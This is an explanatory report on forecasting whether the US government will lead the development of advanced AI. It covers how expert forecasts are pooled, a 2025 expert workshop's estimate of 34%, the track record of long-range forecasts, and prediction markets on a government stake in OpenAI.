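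Neither rule works well when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two people start from the same 10% base rate, and each privately learns a fact, unrelated to the other's, that triples the odds. Each now says 25%, so either rule gives 25%. Someone who knew both facts would triple the odds twice and reach 50%. Some forecasters therefore push a pooled forecast further from the base rate, but this is a mistake if the experts have all read the same newspaper articles, as they often have in this subject.

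Unlike probabilities, costs and dates have no natural upper limit, which makes experts' estimates of them harder to combine. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts seem to have very fat tails, meaning huge misses are fairly common. In simulations of such errors, averaging more forecasts did not always bring the result closer to a stable value. An organiser who asked eleven people what a national AI project would cost should probably report the median, since one answer of $50 trillion would swamp the average.

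Sometimes it is better not to pool experts' forecasts. If half of a group says 5% and the other half says 60%, the average of about 33% matches nobody's view. An official preparing for a project would learn more from hearing why the two halves disagree.

### The workshop of May 2025

In May 2025, Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney used the IDEA protocol to ask whether the US government would build and acquire a very advanced AI system. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that they listed 82 people, invited 26 and recruited 11. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy who had worked in places such as the Department of Defense, the CIA, a national laboratory and the government divisions of two large AI companies.

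A facilitator from RAND led the three-hour online workshop. It began with training for those new to forecasting. In one exercise, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the current Metaculus forecast on a question such as whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2026. Participants then entered their own forecasts and reasons in an app. Next, they saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, looked at the 35 historical cases, discussed their disagreements and gave final forecasts.

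For the main question, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked participants to assume that the first AIR-10 appears in the United States by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a project led by the US government builds and acquires it. An AIR-10 is an AI system that makes leading teams working on AI algorithms and new designs ten times as fast. In principle, researchers could test a candidate system by randomly assigning some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, and others to work for one week with the system. Blinded judges would then compare the results. If nobody ran the test, a panel of experts would decide whether the system qualified. A panel is more likely, because it may be hard to find a leading team that can still work without recent AI.

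As with the historical cases, a project counted as state-led if the government both controlled its development and acquired the result. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave two examples that would each fail this test. In one, the White House gets daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it but never does, and the company keeps the model. In the other, officials have no role in the training, but a law requires the company to give them a copy of any model with important military uses. A combination of the two could pass, so a government could lead a project under this definition without building or funding a data centre.

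On average, participants gave a 34% chance that the first AIR-10 would come from a state-led project. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The policy experts may have known more about what agencies could do, or they may have overestimated the importance of the institutions where they had worked. The groups were small, with five people in one and six in the other, so the gap could also have come from who happened to accept the invitation.

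The participants also divided the total among five forms of project. The numbers in brackets show how many people gave each reason.

| Form | Average forecast | Main reason for | Main reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | The government won't want to pick a winner (4) | Companies that compete may not work well together (2) |
| Single contractor | 9% | Companies would welcome the money and legal protection (2) | The government won't want to pick a winner (2) |
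| Government laboratory | 4% | It could hire researchers if private AGI work were banned (1) | Its computers and staff are far behind the companies' (4) |
| Nationalisation | 4% | A sudden disaster could demand quick action (1) | The public and lobbyists would oppose it (3) |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | A military rival could make a breakthrough (5) | The public and lobbyists would oppose it (3) |

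The five averages add up to 34%, as they should. Seven participants gave parts that summed exactly to their total, three had sums that were off by one percentage point, and one had a sum that was off by eight, so nearly everyone understood the categories.

Part of the consortium's lead comes from its definition, which covers any project with two or more laboratories, whoever owns them. Each of the other forms allows only one laboratory or a single transfer between two. Two participants pointed this out. Another mentioned OpenAI's "merge and assist" clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

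The figure for nationalisation is low partly because it covers only takeovers that happen partway through a project. Two participants thought officials were more likely to take over a company after seeing impressive results from a completed model.

**Reasons for and against a state-led project.** Three people mentioned competition with China, the most common argument for a state-led project. They thought a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or overtaking the United States in AI. One person pointed out that the US government has often led risky technology programmes, although another noted that it has done so less since the Cold War.

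The arguments against were more varied. Four people expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because it believes in markets or lacks in-house skill. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before the government could organise anything. Three thought officials would rather acquire a system once it existed. One wrote that AIR-10 was not "the attention-grabbing" threshold and expected companies to pass it without officials noticing. Another doubted that the government would spend enough to compete.

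The argument about attention has held up fairly well. The AI incidents of 2026 that alarmed Washington involved hacking and encryption, and officials have shown much less public concern about how fast AI speeds up research. The doubt about cooperation looks a little weaker because six competing companies signed the White House accord in September, though promising to hire auditors is much easier than sharing models.

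Participants gave a 46% chance that, if a state-led project built the first AIR-10, the military or an intelligence agency would control it. Policy experts averaged 53% and forecasters 40%. As reasons to expect military control, four people said they thought the government's main motive would be national security, and three cited the Defense Department's large budget. As reasons to doubt it, one person said the Department of Energy had more powerful computers and more experience with national laboratories, and another said military control might exclude foreign researchers, who are important to the leading AI companies.

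If the first AIR-10 appears in the United States by the end of 2035, there is a 16% chance (34% × 46%) that it comes from a project under military or intelligence control. The director of national intelligence was chosen to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is a small reason to raise the 46%.

### What the interval means

The average 90% interval for the main question was 11% to 61%. A range around a probability is a strange idea, because a single event either happens or doesn't, and no experiment can reveal its "true" probability. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range they were 90% sure would contain that forecaster's answer.

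A wide range therefore means that more information could change the forecast a lot. Someone who had to bet today on a single project with a 34% forecast should accept the same odds whether the range was 11% to 61% or 33% to 35%, but the wider range would give them a much better reason to pay for more research before betting.

Hanea and colleagues recommend asking experts for ranges even for one-off events, but then using only each expert's best estimate. Giving a range may make people consider how they could be wrong, though Hanea and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this benefit properly. Anderson-Samways and Delaney kept the ranges and averaged the lower ends and the upper ends separately. That is easy to understand, but the result isn't a 90% interval for the group's average, and with only 11 people it shouldn't be read as one.

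They also tried three more complicated ways of combining the answers, with broadly similar results. One of them, a Bayesian model that started by treating every probability as equally likely, pulled the forecasts towards 50% because there was so little data. They did not report a geometric mean of odds. It would probably be below 34%, because several low forecasts tend to lower it more than they lower the average. Two participants ended with ranges of 0–35% and 1–40%, so the group included some sceptics.

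### Why the discussion changed so little

Eight of the 11 participants said the historical cases had led them to raise their forecasts on the main question. Three of them mentioned megaprojects, the class with the highest state-led share. Yet the participants' first forecasts accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9).

These findings are compatible, because a shift that everyone shares doesn't affect R². If three people start at 10%, 30% and 50% and all move up by ten percentage points, R² is 1 even though the average has risen from 30% to 40%. A high R² shows that the people who started low stayed low compared with the others, but not how far anyone moved or whether the group converged. In this workshop, the changes were small on average, and the participants converged relatively little.

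One explanation is anchoring, which means sticking too close to the first number that comes to mind. Hanea and colleagues saw strong signs of it in other IDEA exercises, where people changed their estimates only when they heard good reasons. Participants at this workshop wrote down a forecast before they saw any of the historical cases, so they could easily have anchored on it.

A more charitable explanation is that the participants judged the new evidence correctly. The organisers' tool gave a probability of 59%, but it was based on only 35 cases, none of them an AI megaproject. A participant who moved from 20% to 25% would have given the tool about an eighth of the weight in her forecast, which seems reasonable for a small dataset about other technologies. Professional forecasters and policy experts had probably heard most of the arguments before, so they may have learned little from three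 hours of discussion.

The participants may also have disagreed about questions the workshop couldn't settle, such as how fast AI will advance or how the US government reacts under pressure. Experts and skilled forecasters also failed to converge in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they debated threats to humanity for months.

The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If anchoring held people back, the final average should have been higher, perhaps a good part of the way from 34% to 59%. If they weighed the evidence well, 34% is the better figure. The workshop can't settle this, because the analysis combines the period when participants first saw one another's forecasts with the period when they saw the historical cases. Their comments are the only clue to what changed their forecasts. A future organiser could learn more by showing half of the participants the historical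 cases before they make any forecast. If that half's final forecasts were much higher than the other half's, anchoring would be the likely cause.

The discussion made the two most sceptical participants less certain, though they still thought a state-led project unlikely. Their ranges widened considerably, from 2–16% and 0–25% to those given above. Other participants grew more certain, so the average width of the ranges hardly changed, from 49 to 50 percentage points.

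The selection of participants may have affected the forecasts more than the workshop discussion did. The organisers found some participants through their own professional networks, and 15 of the 26 people they invited didn't take part. People who consider a government project absurd may be less willing to spend three hours on it. If so, the average forecast would be too high. Choosing forecasters with strong records serves some of the same purpose as Cooke's test questions, but those records come mainly from questions with much shorter deadlines.

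### What 34% leaves out

The workshop's question was who would build the first AIR-10. Forecasting whether the government will launch a project requires at least two more numbers.

The first is the chance of the condition, that an AIR-10 appears in the United States before any other country and by the end of 2035. If that chance is 30%, the chance that the condition is met and the AIR-10 is state-led is 10%. If it is 80%, the combined chance is 27%. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over the past five years. That should raise the chance of the condition, although AGI and AIR-10 are different thresholds. Rewording a survey question can also move the expected date by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

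An earlier date may also lower the 34%. Suppose a participant gave a state-led project a 20% chance if AIR-10 arrived by the end of 2028 and 43% if it arrived later, and thought an early arrival 40% likely. Her answer to the workshop's question would be 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.43, or 34%. If faster progress then convinced her that an early arrival was 70% likely, her answer would fall to 27%. But if her estimate of the chance that the condition is met rose from 50% to 80% at the same time, the combined chance would rise from 17% to 22%. A forecaster could therefore report the same change of mind as either bad or good news for a government project.

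The other missing number is the chance that a project comes first once the government has launched it. A state-led project that finishes six months behind a private company is still a state-led project, but it counts as a "no" in the workshop. Dividing 34% by the project's chance of coming first gives the chance that one was under way:

| Chance that a launched project comes first | Implied chance of a launch before the first AIR-10 |
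|---|---|
| 90% | 38% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 40% | 85% |

These figures still assume that the condition holds, and they leave out projects that begin after the first AIR-10. Several participants noted that the government may care more about later, more powerful systems, which is a reason to expect some projects to start after that point. The chance that the United States starts some kind of state-led project by 2035 could therefore be far higher than 34%, even if we fully accept the workshop's result.

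A Manhattan Project isn't necessarily that likely, because a consortium could meet both parts of the test without costing the government anything, by giving an official the power to stop a training run and a right to the finished model. Such an arrangement would not reach Nicholas Carlini's $10 billion threshold, let alone 0.1% of GDP. The workshop's 34% is too low for state-led projects in general, but it may be too high for very expensive ones.

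At about the same time, Metaculus members gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI", a more powerful kind of system. This later threshold gives governments more time to start, which might raise the figure. The Metaculus question also isn't limited to systems developed in the United States, and respondents may interpret "government project" differently. Metaculus members seem to be more sceptical than the workshop's participants were, but the differences in wording make it impossible to say by how much.

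An organiser interested in the launch could ask about it directly. Sarma and colleagues want more questions that depend on a decision someone could take, since officials have little use for a forecast that ignores what they might do. For example, experts could estimate the chance that Congress appropriates at least $32 billion for a single AI project by the end of 2030, first assuming that the Super Intelligence Force becomes a permanent agency and then assuming that it doesn't. One of the two conditions would come true, and anyone could score the estimates made under that condition in early 2031.

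## How accurate long-range forecasts of government action have been

Estimates that nobody can score until 2031 are of limited use to an official who has to decide something in 2026, so she would want to know how accurate past forecasts of government decisions were when made years ahead. There is surprisingly little evidence on this. Researchers have scored long-range forecasts of politics in general, long-range forecasts of technology, and short-range forecasts of government decisions, but hardly any of those forecasts were about a sudden decision several years away.

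### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability, with the three adding up to 100%. The deadlines ranged from a year or two to about ten years.

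On average, the experts Tetlock studied did about as well as random guessing, and clearly worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many small ones, and their forecasts were worst on long-range questions in their own field. This is a reason for caution about anyone who predicts a government AI project from a single theory of great-power rivalry.

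Tetlock's questions covered gradual policy changes, such as changes in spending and deficits, and some abrupt events, such as leaders losing power. They weren't designed to test forecasts of whether a government would create a particular programme. But the experts tended to overestimate the probability of change, and this probably applies to forecasts of a national AI project too, since it would be a very large change.

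In 2023 Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen published *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which assessed forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because change is rare and slow, which gave the experts a fair chance of being right. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it more accurately than other experts did. Specialists in borders were no better than other experts at forecasting border changes, and accuracy fell faster for borders than for proliferation as the horizon lengthened.

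The nuclear result is the most encouraging for forecasting a national AI project. Nuclear weapons programmes are expensive and state-run, and a few people usually decide on them in secret. However, the countries that tested weapons after 1988 had been working on them for years, so a specialist could have done well by knowing which programmes were already under way. It is probably easier to forecast that an existing programme will succeed than that a government will start one.

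The best evidence on sudden decisions comes from the forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Forecasters answered about 500 questions, including whether countries would sign agreements, test weapons or leave the euro. The top 2% of volunteers, whom the project called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days before the outcome than ordinary volunteers were 100 days before it.

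Nearly all of those questions closed within a year. Tetlock later wrote that the expert forecasts in his first study approached chance at about five years out. A question about a government AI project before 2029 looks between one and five years ahead, and one about 2035 looks more than five years ahead.

### Technology forecasts

Technology forecasts look much more accurate, at least at first. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked 81 predictions about 2020 that five sets of authors had made between 1991 and 2000. One of the sources was a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the predictions separately and could give partial credit, such as 0.5 for a half-true prediction. The average score was 0.76.

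A score of 0.76 doesn't mean that a forecaster who gives a 76% chance will be right 76% of the time. The scored predictions contain no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. Kott and Perconti removed the hedges that were common in the original forecasts, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available". They also dropped predictions that were too vague to judge, and didn't count the important technologies that all five sources had failed to predict.

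The scoring rule was also generous. A prediction was correct if a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had bought it. By a similar rule, a forecast of a national AI project by 2028 would be correct if some government merely had the means to run one. Kott and Perconti had good reason to choose this rule, since they wanted to measure technical progress alone and thought political developments deserved separate forecasts. But their 0.76 therefore doesn't reflect whether governments chose to act, which is what someone forecasting a government commitment needs to know.

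Stricter rules give much lower figures. Fye and colleagues, whose 2013 study Kott and Perconti describe, counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore needed the technology to arrive between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, and only 14% of longer ones. If the technology in the example had arrived in 2005, the Army scientists would have marked the forecast right and Fye would have marked it wrong. This difference in scoring alone could explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%.

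Accuracy also varied by subject. In the Army study, predictions about sensors, communications and cyber operations averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar split in 2002 when he checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest. He suggested that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Launches of American megaprojects have not followed a steady trend that forecasters could extend in the same way.

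Few studies have checked how long-range Delphi forecasts turned out. In 1981 a Delphi panel considered 18 possible developments in American mental health care over the next 30 years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Parente and Anderson-Parente's 2011 follow-up found that 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Random guessing would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time, so the panel probably had some skill. Health care depends partly on government policy, but a development that can happen at any point in 30 years is easier to predict than a sudden decision with a deadline.

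### Forecasts of AI, and forecasts by AI

In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute. Most of its famous questions are about the year 2100, but some had deadlines within three years. The institute published the results of these shorter-term questions in 2025 and found no clear overall difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

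Superforecasters and AI experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions covered AI performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual results a 10% chance, and the AI experts gave them 25%. For the gold medal, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2% and 9%. Surveys of AI researchers show a similar late correction. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

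These four surprises are weaker evidence against the experts than four independent ones would be, because faster progress in language models caused them all. Even so, they suggest that experts' dates for powerful AI systems are still too late. Tetlock's study suggests the opposite error in politics, where experts expected too much change. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to advance too slowly and the government to respond too quickly, and the two mistakes might partly cancel out in her forecast of a project. She couldn't count on that, because the two errors were measured in different people and different decades.

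**AI systems as forecasters** have improved quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people in a continuing test, ForecastBench. The test uses only questions about events that have not happened yet, so a system can't have read the answers during training. In October 2025, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI system had 0.101 (lower is better). By extending the trend, the institute estimated that AI would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

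That date has now passed, but the trend line was only a projection, and catching up on the whole test would not show that AI systems had caught up on policy questions. Half of the questions come from data series such as share prices, temperatures and counts of armed clashes. Many of the others come from prediction markets, where a system that sees the current price can do well by staying close to it. Most of the questions resolved so far are also short-range. An AI system might be better than any person at forecasting next month's interest rate and still be no better than people at forecasting whether a president will start a Manhattan Project for AI.

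Testing AI on older decisions doesn't solve the problem. For example, asking a current model to forecast from January 1961 whether the United States will go to the Moon wouldn't be a sensible test, because its training data includes thousands of accounts of the landing.

### A government stake in OpenAI

Prediction markets are another source of forecasts. On the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, people bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 13 cents implies a probability of about 13%. In 2026, both exchanges had contracts on whether the US government would take a stake in OpenAI by the end of the year.

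A US government stake in OpenAI was plausible. The government had bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a stake to the Trump administration early that year, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*. By October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to shares, costing around $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. That is about two deals a month. A forecaster could have been nearly certain that the government would buy into some company in the second half of the year, but the chance for any one named company was much smaller.

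The prices in this table come from copies of the markets and from reports about them.

| Date in 2026 | Exchange | Chance of a stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Kalshi | 20% |
| 18 May | Polymarket | 13% |
| 2 June | Kalshi | Rises from 2% to 13% |
| 5 June | Kalshi | Rises from 19% to 55% |
| Early June, at the peak | Probably Kalshi | 64% |
| 9 June | Kalshi | Falls from 40% to 26% |
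| 10 June | Kalshi | Rises from 24% to 44% |
| 10 June or soon after | Kalshi | 32% |
| 14 July | Probably Polymarket | 16% |

The March price is from Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?*, and the May price is from Orrery's *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?*. Octagon AI (2026) recorded the swings in June. The peak is from Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026), which doesn't name the exchange but uses the title of Kalshi's market.

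In the first week of June, the news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about receiving shares. President Trump then told reporters aboard Air Force One that his team would look into giving the public "pieces" of the companies, according to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026). He called the idea "a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders, who rarely agrees with Trump, wanted a one-time tax that would take half of the stock of large AI companies for the public.

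None of this was a decision. No one had published terms, a price or a legal basis, and Prediction Hunt warned that 64% might be too high because a deal would probably need legislation and the consent of OpenAI's investors. On 2 July the Financial Times reported a much more definite proposal: Altman had suggested that OpenAI give the government 5%, worth about $42.6 billion, if its main competitors did the same. That stake would have been worth more than the government had spent on all 43 of its deals. Yet twelve days later the market price was only 16%, according to a copy of what appears to be a Polymarket listing (Accrue's *Which companies will the US take a stake in*).

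The 16% is the contract's latest available price. On 25 November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the stake as something Altman had proposed in July. The contracts run until 31 December, so "no" is now very likely. If the answer is "no", a forecast of 64% will get a Brier score of 0.41 and one of 13% will get 0.02. One bad score proves little, but the price movement is also informative.

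If a price is an honest probability and moves only on real news, its squared changes over the life of the contract should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting price. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed this into a test of excess movement in 2021. For a contract starting at 19%, the total should average 0.19 × 0.81, or 0.15. The moves of 36, 14 and 20 percentage points on three days in June already come to

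0.36² + 0.14² + 0.20² = 0.13 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.19.

The contract moved more in a week than it should have, on average, in seven months. This is what one would expect if traders overreacted to politicians' statements, though a single contract can exceed the average without anything being wrong.

On 21 May the government signed letters of intent to take small stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, including Rigetti Computing. By mid-June Kalshi's traders put the chance of a stake in Rigetti at 79%. A July copy of the market page shows Rigetti at 91% and OpenAI at 16%. Traders seem to have been right to give more lasting weight to a signed letter, even a non-binding one, than to a president's remarks.

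A government can own a stake in a company without controlling it. Intel's deal gave the government no seats on the board, and a 5% holding in OpenAI would not have let officials decide when to train a model or take possession of the finished system. The government gained more control over U.S. Steel without buying any shares. When a Japanese company bought the steelmaker, Washington got a "golden share" that let it veto plant closures and other major decisions, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. A golden share in an AI company might be an important step towards a state-led project, but it probably would not have counted under Polymarket's rules, which require equity or something equivalent.

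### What a market price is worth

People had bet very little money on the OpenAI contracts. When Orrery recorded the price of 13%, people had traded only about $1,200 on the Polymarket contract since it opened, and nothing in the previous day. Unfilled orders totaled about $3,000. The same page showed a rise of 17.5 percentage points in the chance of a stake in the drug company Eli Lilly, with a trading volume of $5.

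The small sums also discourage anyone from correcting a price. Suppose an analyst spent a week studying the talks and concluded that the true chance was 30%, not the market's 13%. She might be able to buy 1,000 contracts as the price climbed steadily from 13 to 30 cents. Her average cost would be about 21.5 cents, so her expected profit would be about $85 for a week's work.

People often explain these movements more confidently than they should. Octagon AI, whose commentary is machine-written, attributed the 10 June jump mainly to a 5 June news report, although the price had fallen sharply on 9 June. It attributed the 2 June rise to OpenAI's new business products, which have no obvious connection with government ownership. A couple of impatient buyers in a thinly traded market would explain either move just as well.

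Larger markets are more reliable, but more money doesn't guarantee accuracy. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last weeks of the 2024 American election campaign. By their measure, 93% of the markets on the small exchange PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, where people had bet far more. Prices for the same event also differed between exchanges, so an official who quotes "the market" should name the exchange.

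Prediction markets tend to overprice unlikely events. In *Makers and Takers* (2025), Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If the loss rate were the same at every price below 10 cents, an event priced at 5 cents would have a true chance of about 2%. Some buyers may enjoy a cheap bet on a dramatic event, as they would a lottery ticket. Most Kalshi contracts cover sport, finance and other matters that settle quickly, so the overpricing could be larger or smaller for a government AI project.

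Longer deadlines make the problem worse. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that market prices were well calibrated close to the outcome, but that prices for distant events were biased towards 50%. Interest rates are part of the reason. Suppose a contract on a national AI project runs for three years, and everyone knows the project won't happen. A trader could buy "no" for 92 cents and collect $1 at the end, but the same 92 cents would grow to $1.03 in a savings account at 4%, so she has no reason to buy. A "yes" price of up to about 11% can therefore persist, unless the exchange pays interest on traders' tied-up money. For the OpenAI contract in June, with seven months left, this effect was worth only about two cents.

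Metaculus avoids this problem because its members don't stake money. On 18 November 2025, 82 forecasters gave a 20% chance in Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or project before 2029?* (2025). If control was equally likely at any time before the deadline and no qualifying takeover has happened since, the chance should have fallen to about 14% by early December 2026, because a third of the time had passed.

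News from 2026 could easily outweigh that fall. In June, according to Avcioglu, Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with a government export-control directive, and restored it only after officials were satisfied. Such an order gives the government far less control than running the company would, but it shows how quickly the government can intervene. The 20% may therefore still be reasonable. The question will stop accepting forecasts at the end of 2027, a year before the deadline, so forecasters won't be able to react to events in 2028, a presidential election year.

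At about the same time, other answers on Metaculus implied a 50% chance of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AI project by late November 2027. That seems high next to a 20% chance of government control by the end of 2028, but the two forecasts are compatible if many members expected the project to be in another country, or to be an American one in which private companies stayed in charge.

### How many outcomes it takes

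The May 2025 workshop gave a 34% chance that a US government-led project would build the first system in its category. If a sceptical group gave the same kind of event a 20% chance, then to find out which group was right, a researcher would need many similar questions on which the two groups gave these same forecasts.

With 70 independent questions, about 24 events should happen if the true rate is 34%, and 14 if it is 20%, though chance will move both totals. If the rate is 20%, the standard deviation of the total is √(70 × 0.20 × 0.80), or 3.3, and 21 or more events will happen only about 3% of the time. If the rate is 34%, 21 or more will happen about 80% of the time. The researcher can therefore reject the 20% forecast if at least 21 events happen. With 40 questions and an equally strict test, she would detect a 34% rate only a little more than half the time.

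The number needed depends mostly on how far apart the forecasts are.

| Forecasts to tell apart | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 5 |
| 20% and 50% | About 16 |
| 20% and 34% | About 70 |
| 20% and 25% | About 530 |

A track record can quickly show that a forecaster is wildly wrong, but it can hardly ever show which of two sensible forecasters is better. An organiser who asked about ten different governments every five years would need 35 years to collect seventy answers.

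Those answers wouldn't be independent either. The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts both rose in June 2026 because Trump's remarks applied to both companies. If questions come in groups of ten and the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many questions than if they were independent, or about 260. Most questions about American AI policy over the next two years involve the same president, so the real correlation could be higher.

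### Scoring the steps instead

One way round the shortage is to score forecasts of smaller events that precede a commitment. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones in AI, and organisers could do the same for government. They could ask a hundred questions that could be answered within a year, such as whether Congress will fund a particular office, whether an agency will sign a contract by a certain date, or how many companies the government will have bought stakes in by next July. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) tracks every equity deal the US government announces with a private American company, and its terms, so questions about the next deal would be easy to settle.

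Forecasters who do well on questions about the earlier steps would usefully show that they follow the subject closely and don't exaggerate, but the final decision may depend on something those steps never tested. Suppose two forecasters agree that there is an 80% chance of a new federal AI agency, a 60% chance that Congress then funds it, and a 50% chance that it then draws up a plan for a huge project. They disagree only about whether the president would approve the plan, which one puts at 80% and the other at 20%. Their forecasts for the project are therefore about 19% and 5%, but they will get the same scores on the first three steps, however many times an organiser scores them.

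In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how accurate people were on the near-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. Three years of results therefore gave almost no evidence about which side was right in the long-range dispute, although they gave some about who was good at short-range forecasting.

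Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing steps on which the two sides disagree. Suppose someone gives a project a 10% chance, and a step would happen 60% of the time if a project was coming and 50% of the time if it wasn't. Seeing the step should raise her forecast only to 12%. If the step would happen only 10% of the time without a project coming, seeing it should raise her forecast to 40%. A larger Genesis budget is probably weak evidence, since Congress might increase it for many reasons. An order moving the leading companies' researchers to a guarded site would be strong evidence, but much of the decision would already have been made by then.

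In their 2023 paper, Tetlock and his colleagues proposed that rival schools of thought negotiate forecasting questions and agree in advance how much each answer should change their minds. For a government AI project, someone who thinks it inevitable and someone who thinks it absurd could each write down what they expect by the end of 2027. It would be hard to find events that both accept as a fair test. Someone who expects a sudden crisis to force the decision could reasonably predict nothing unusual until the week it happens, and until then her forecasts would score as well as the sceptic's.
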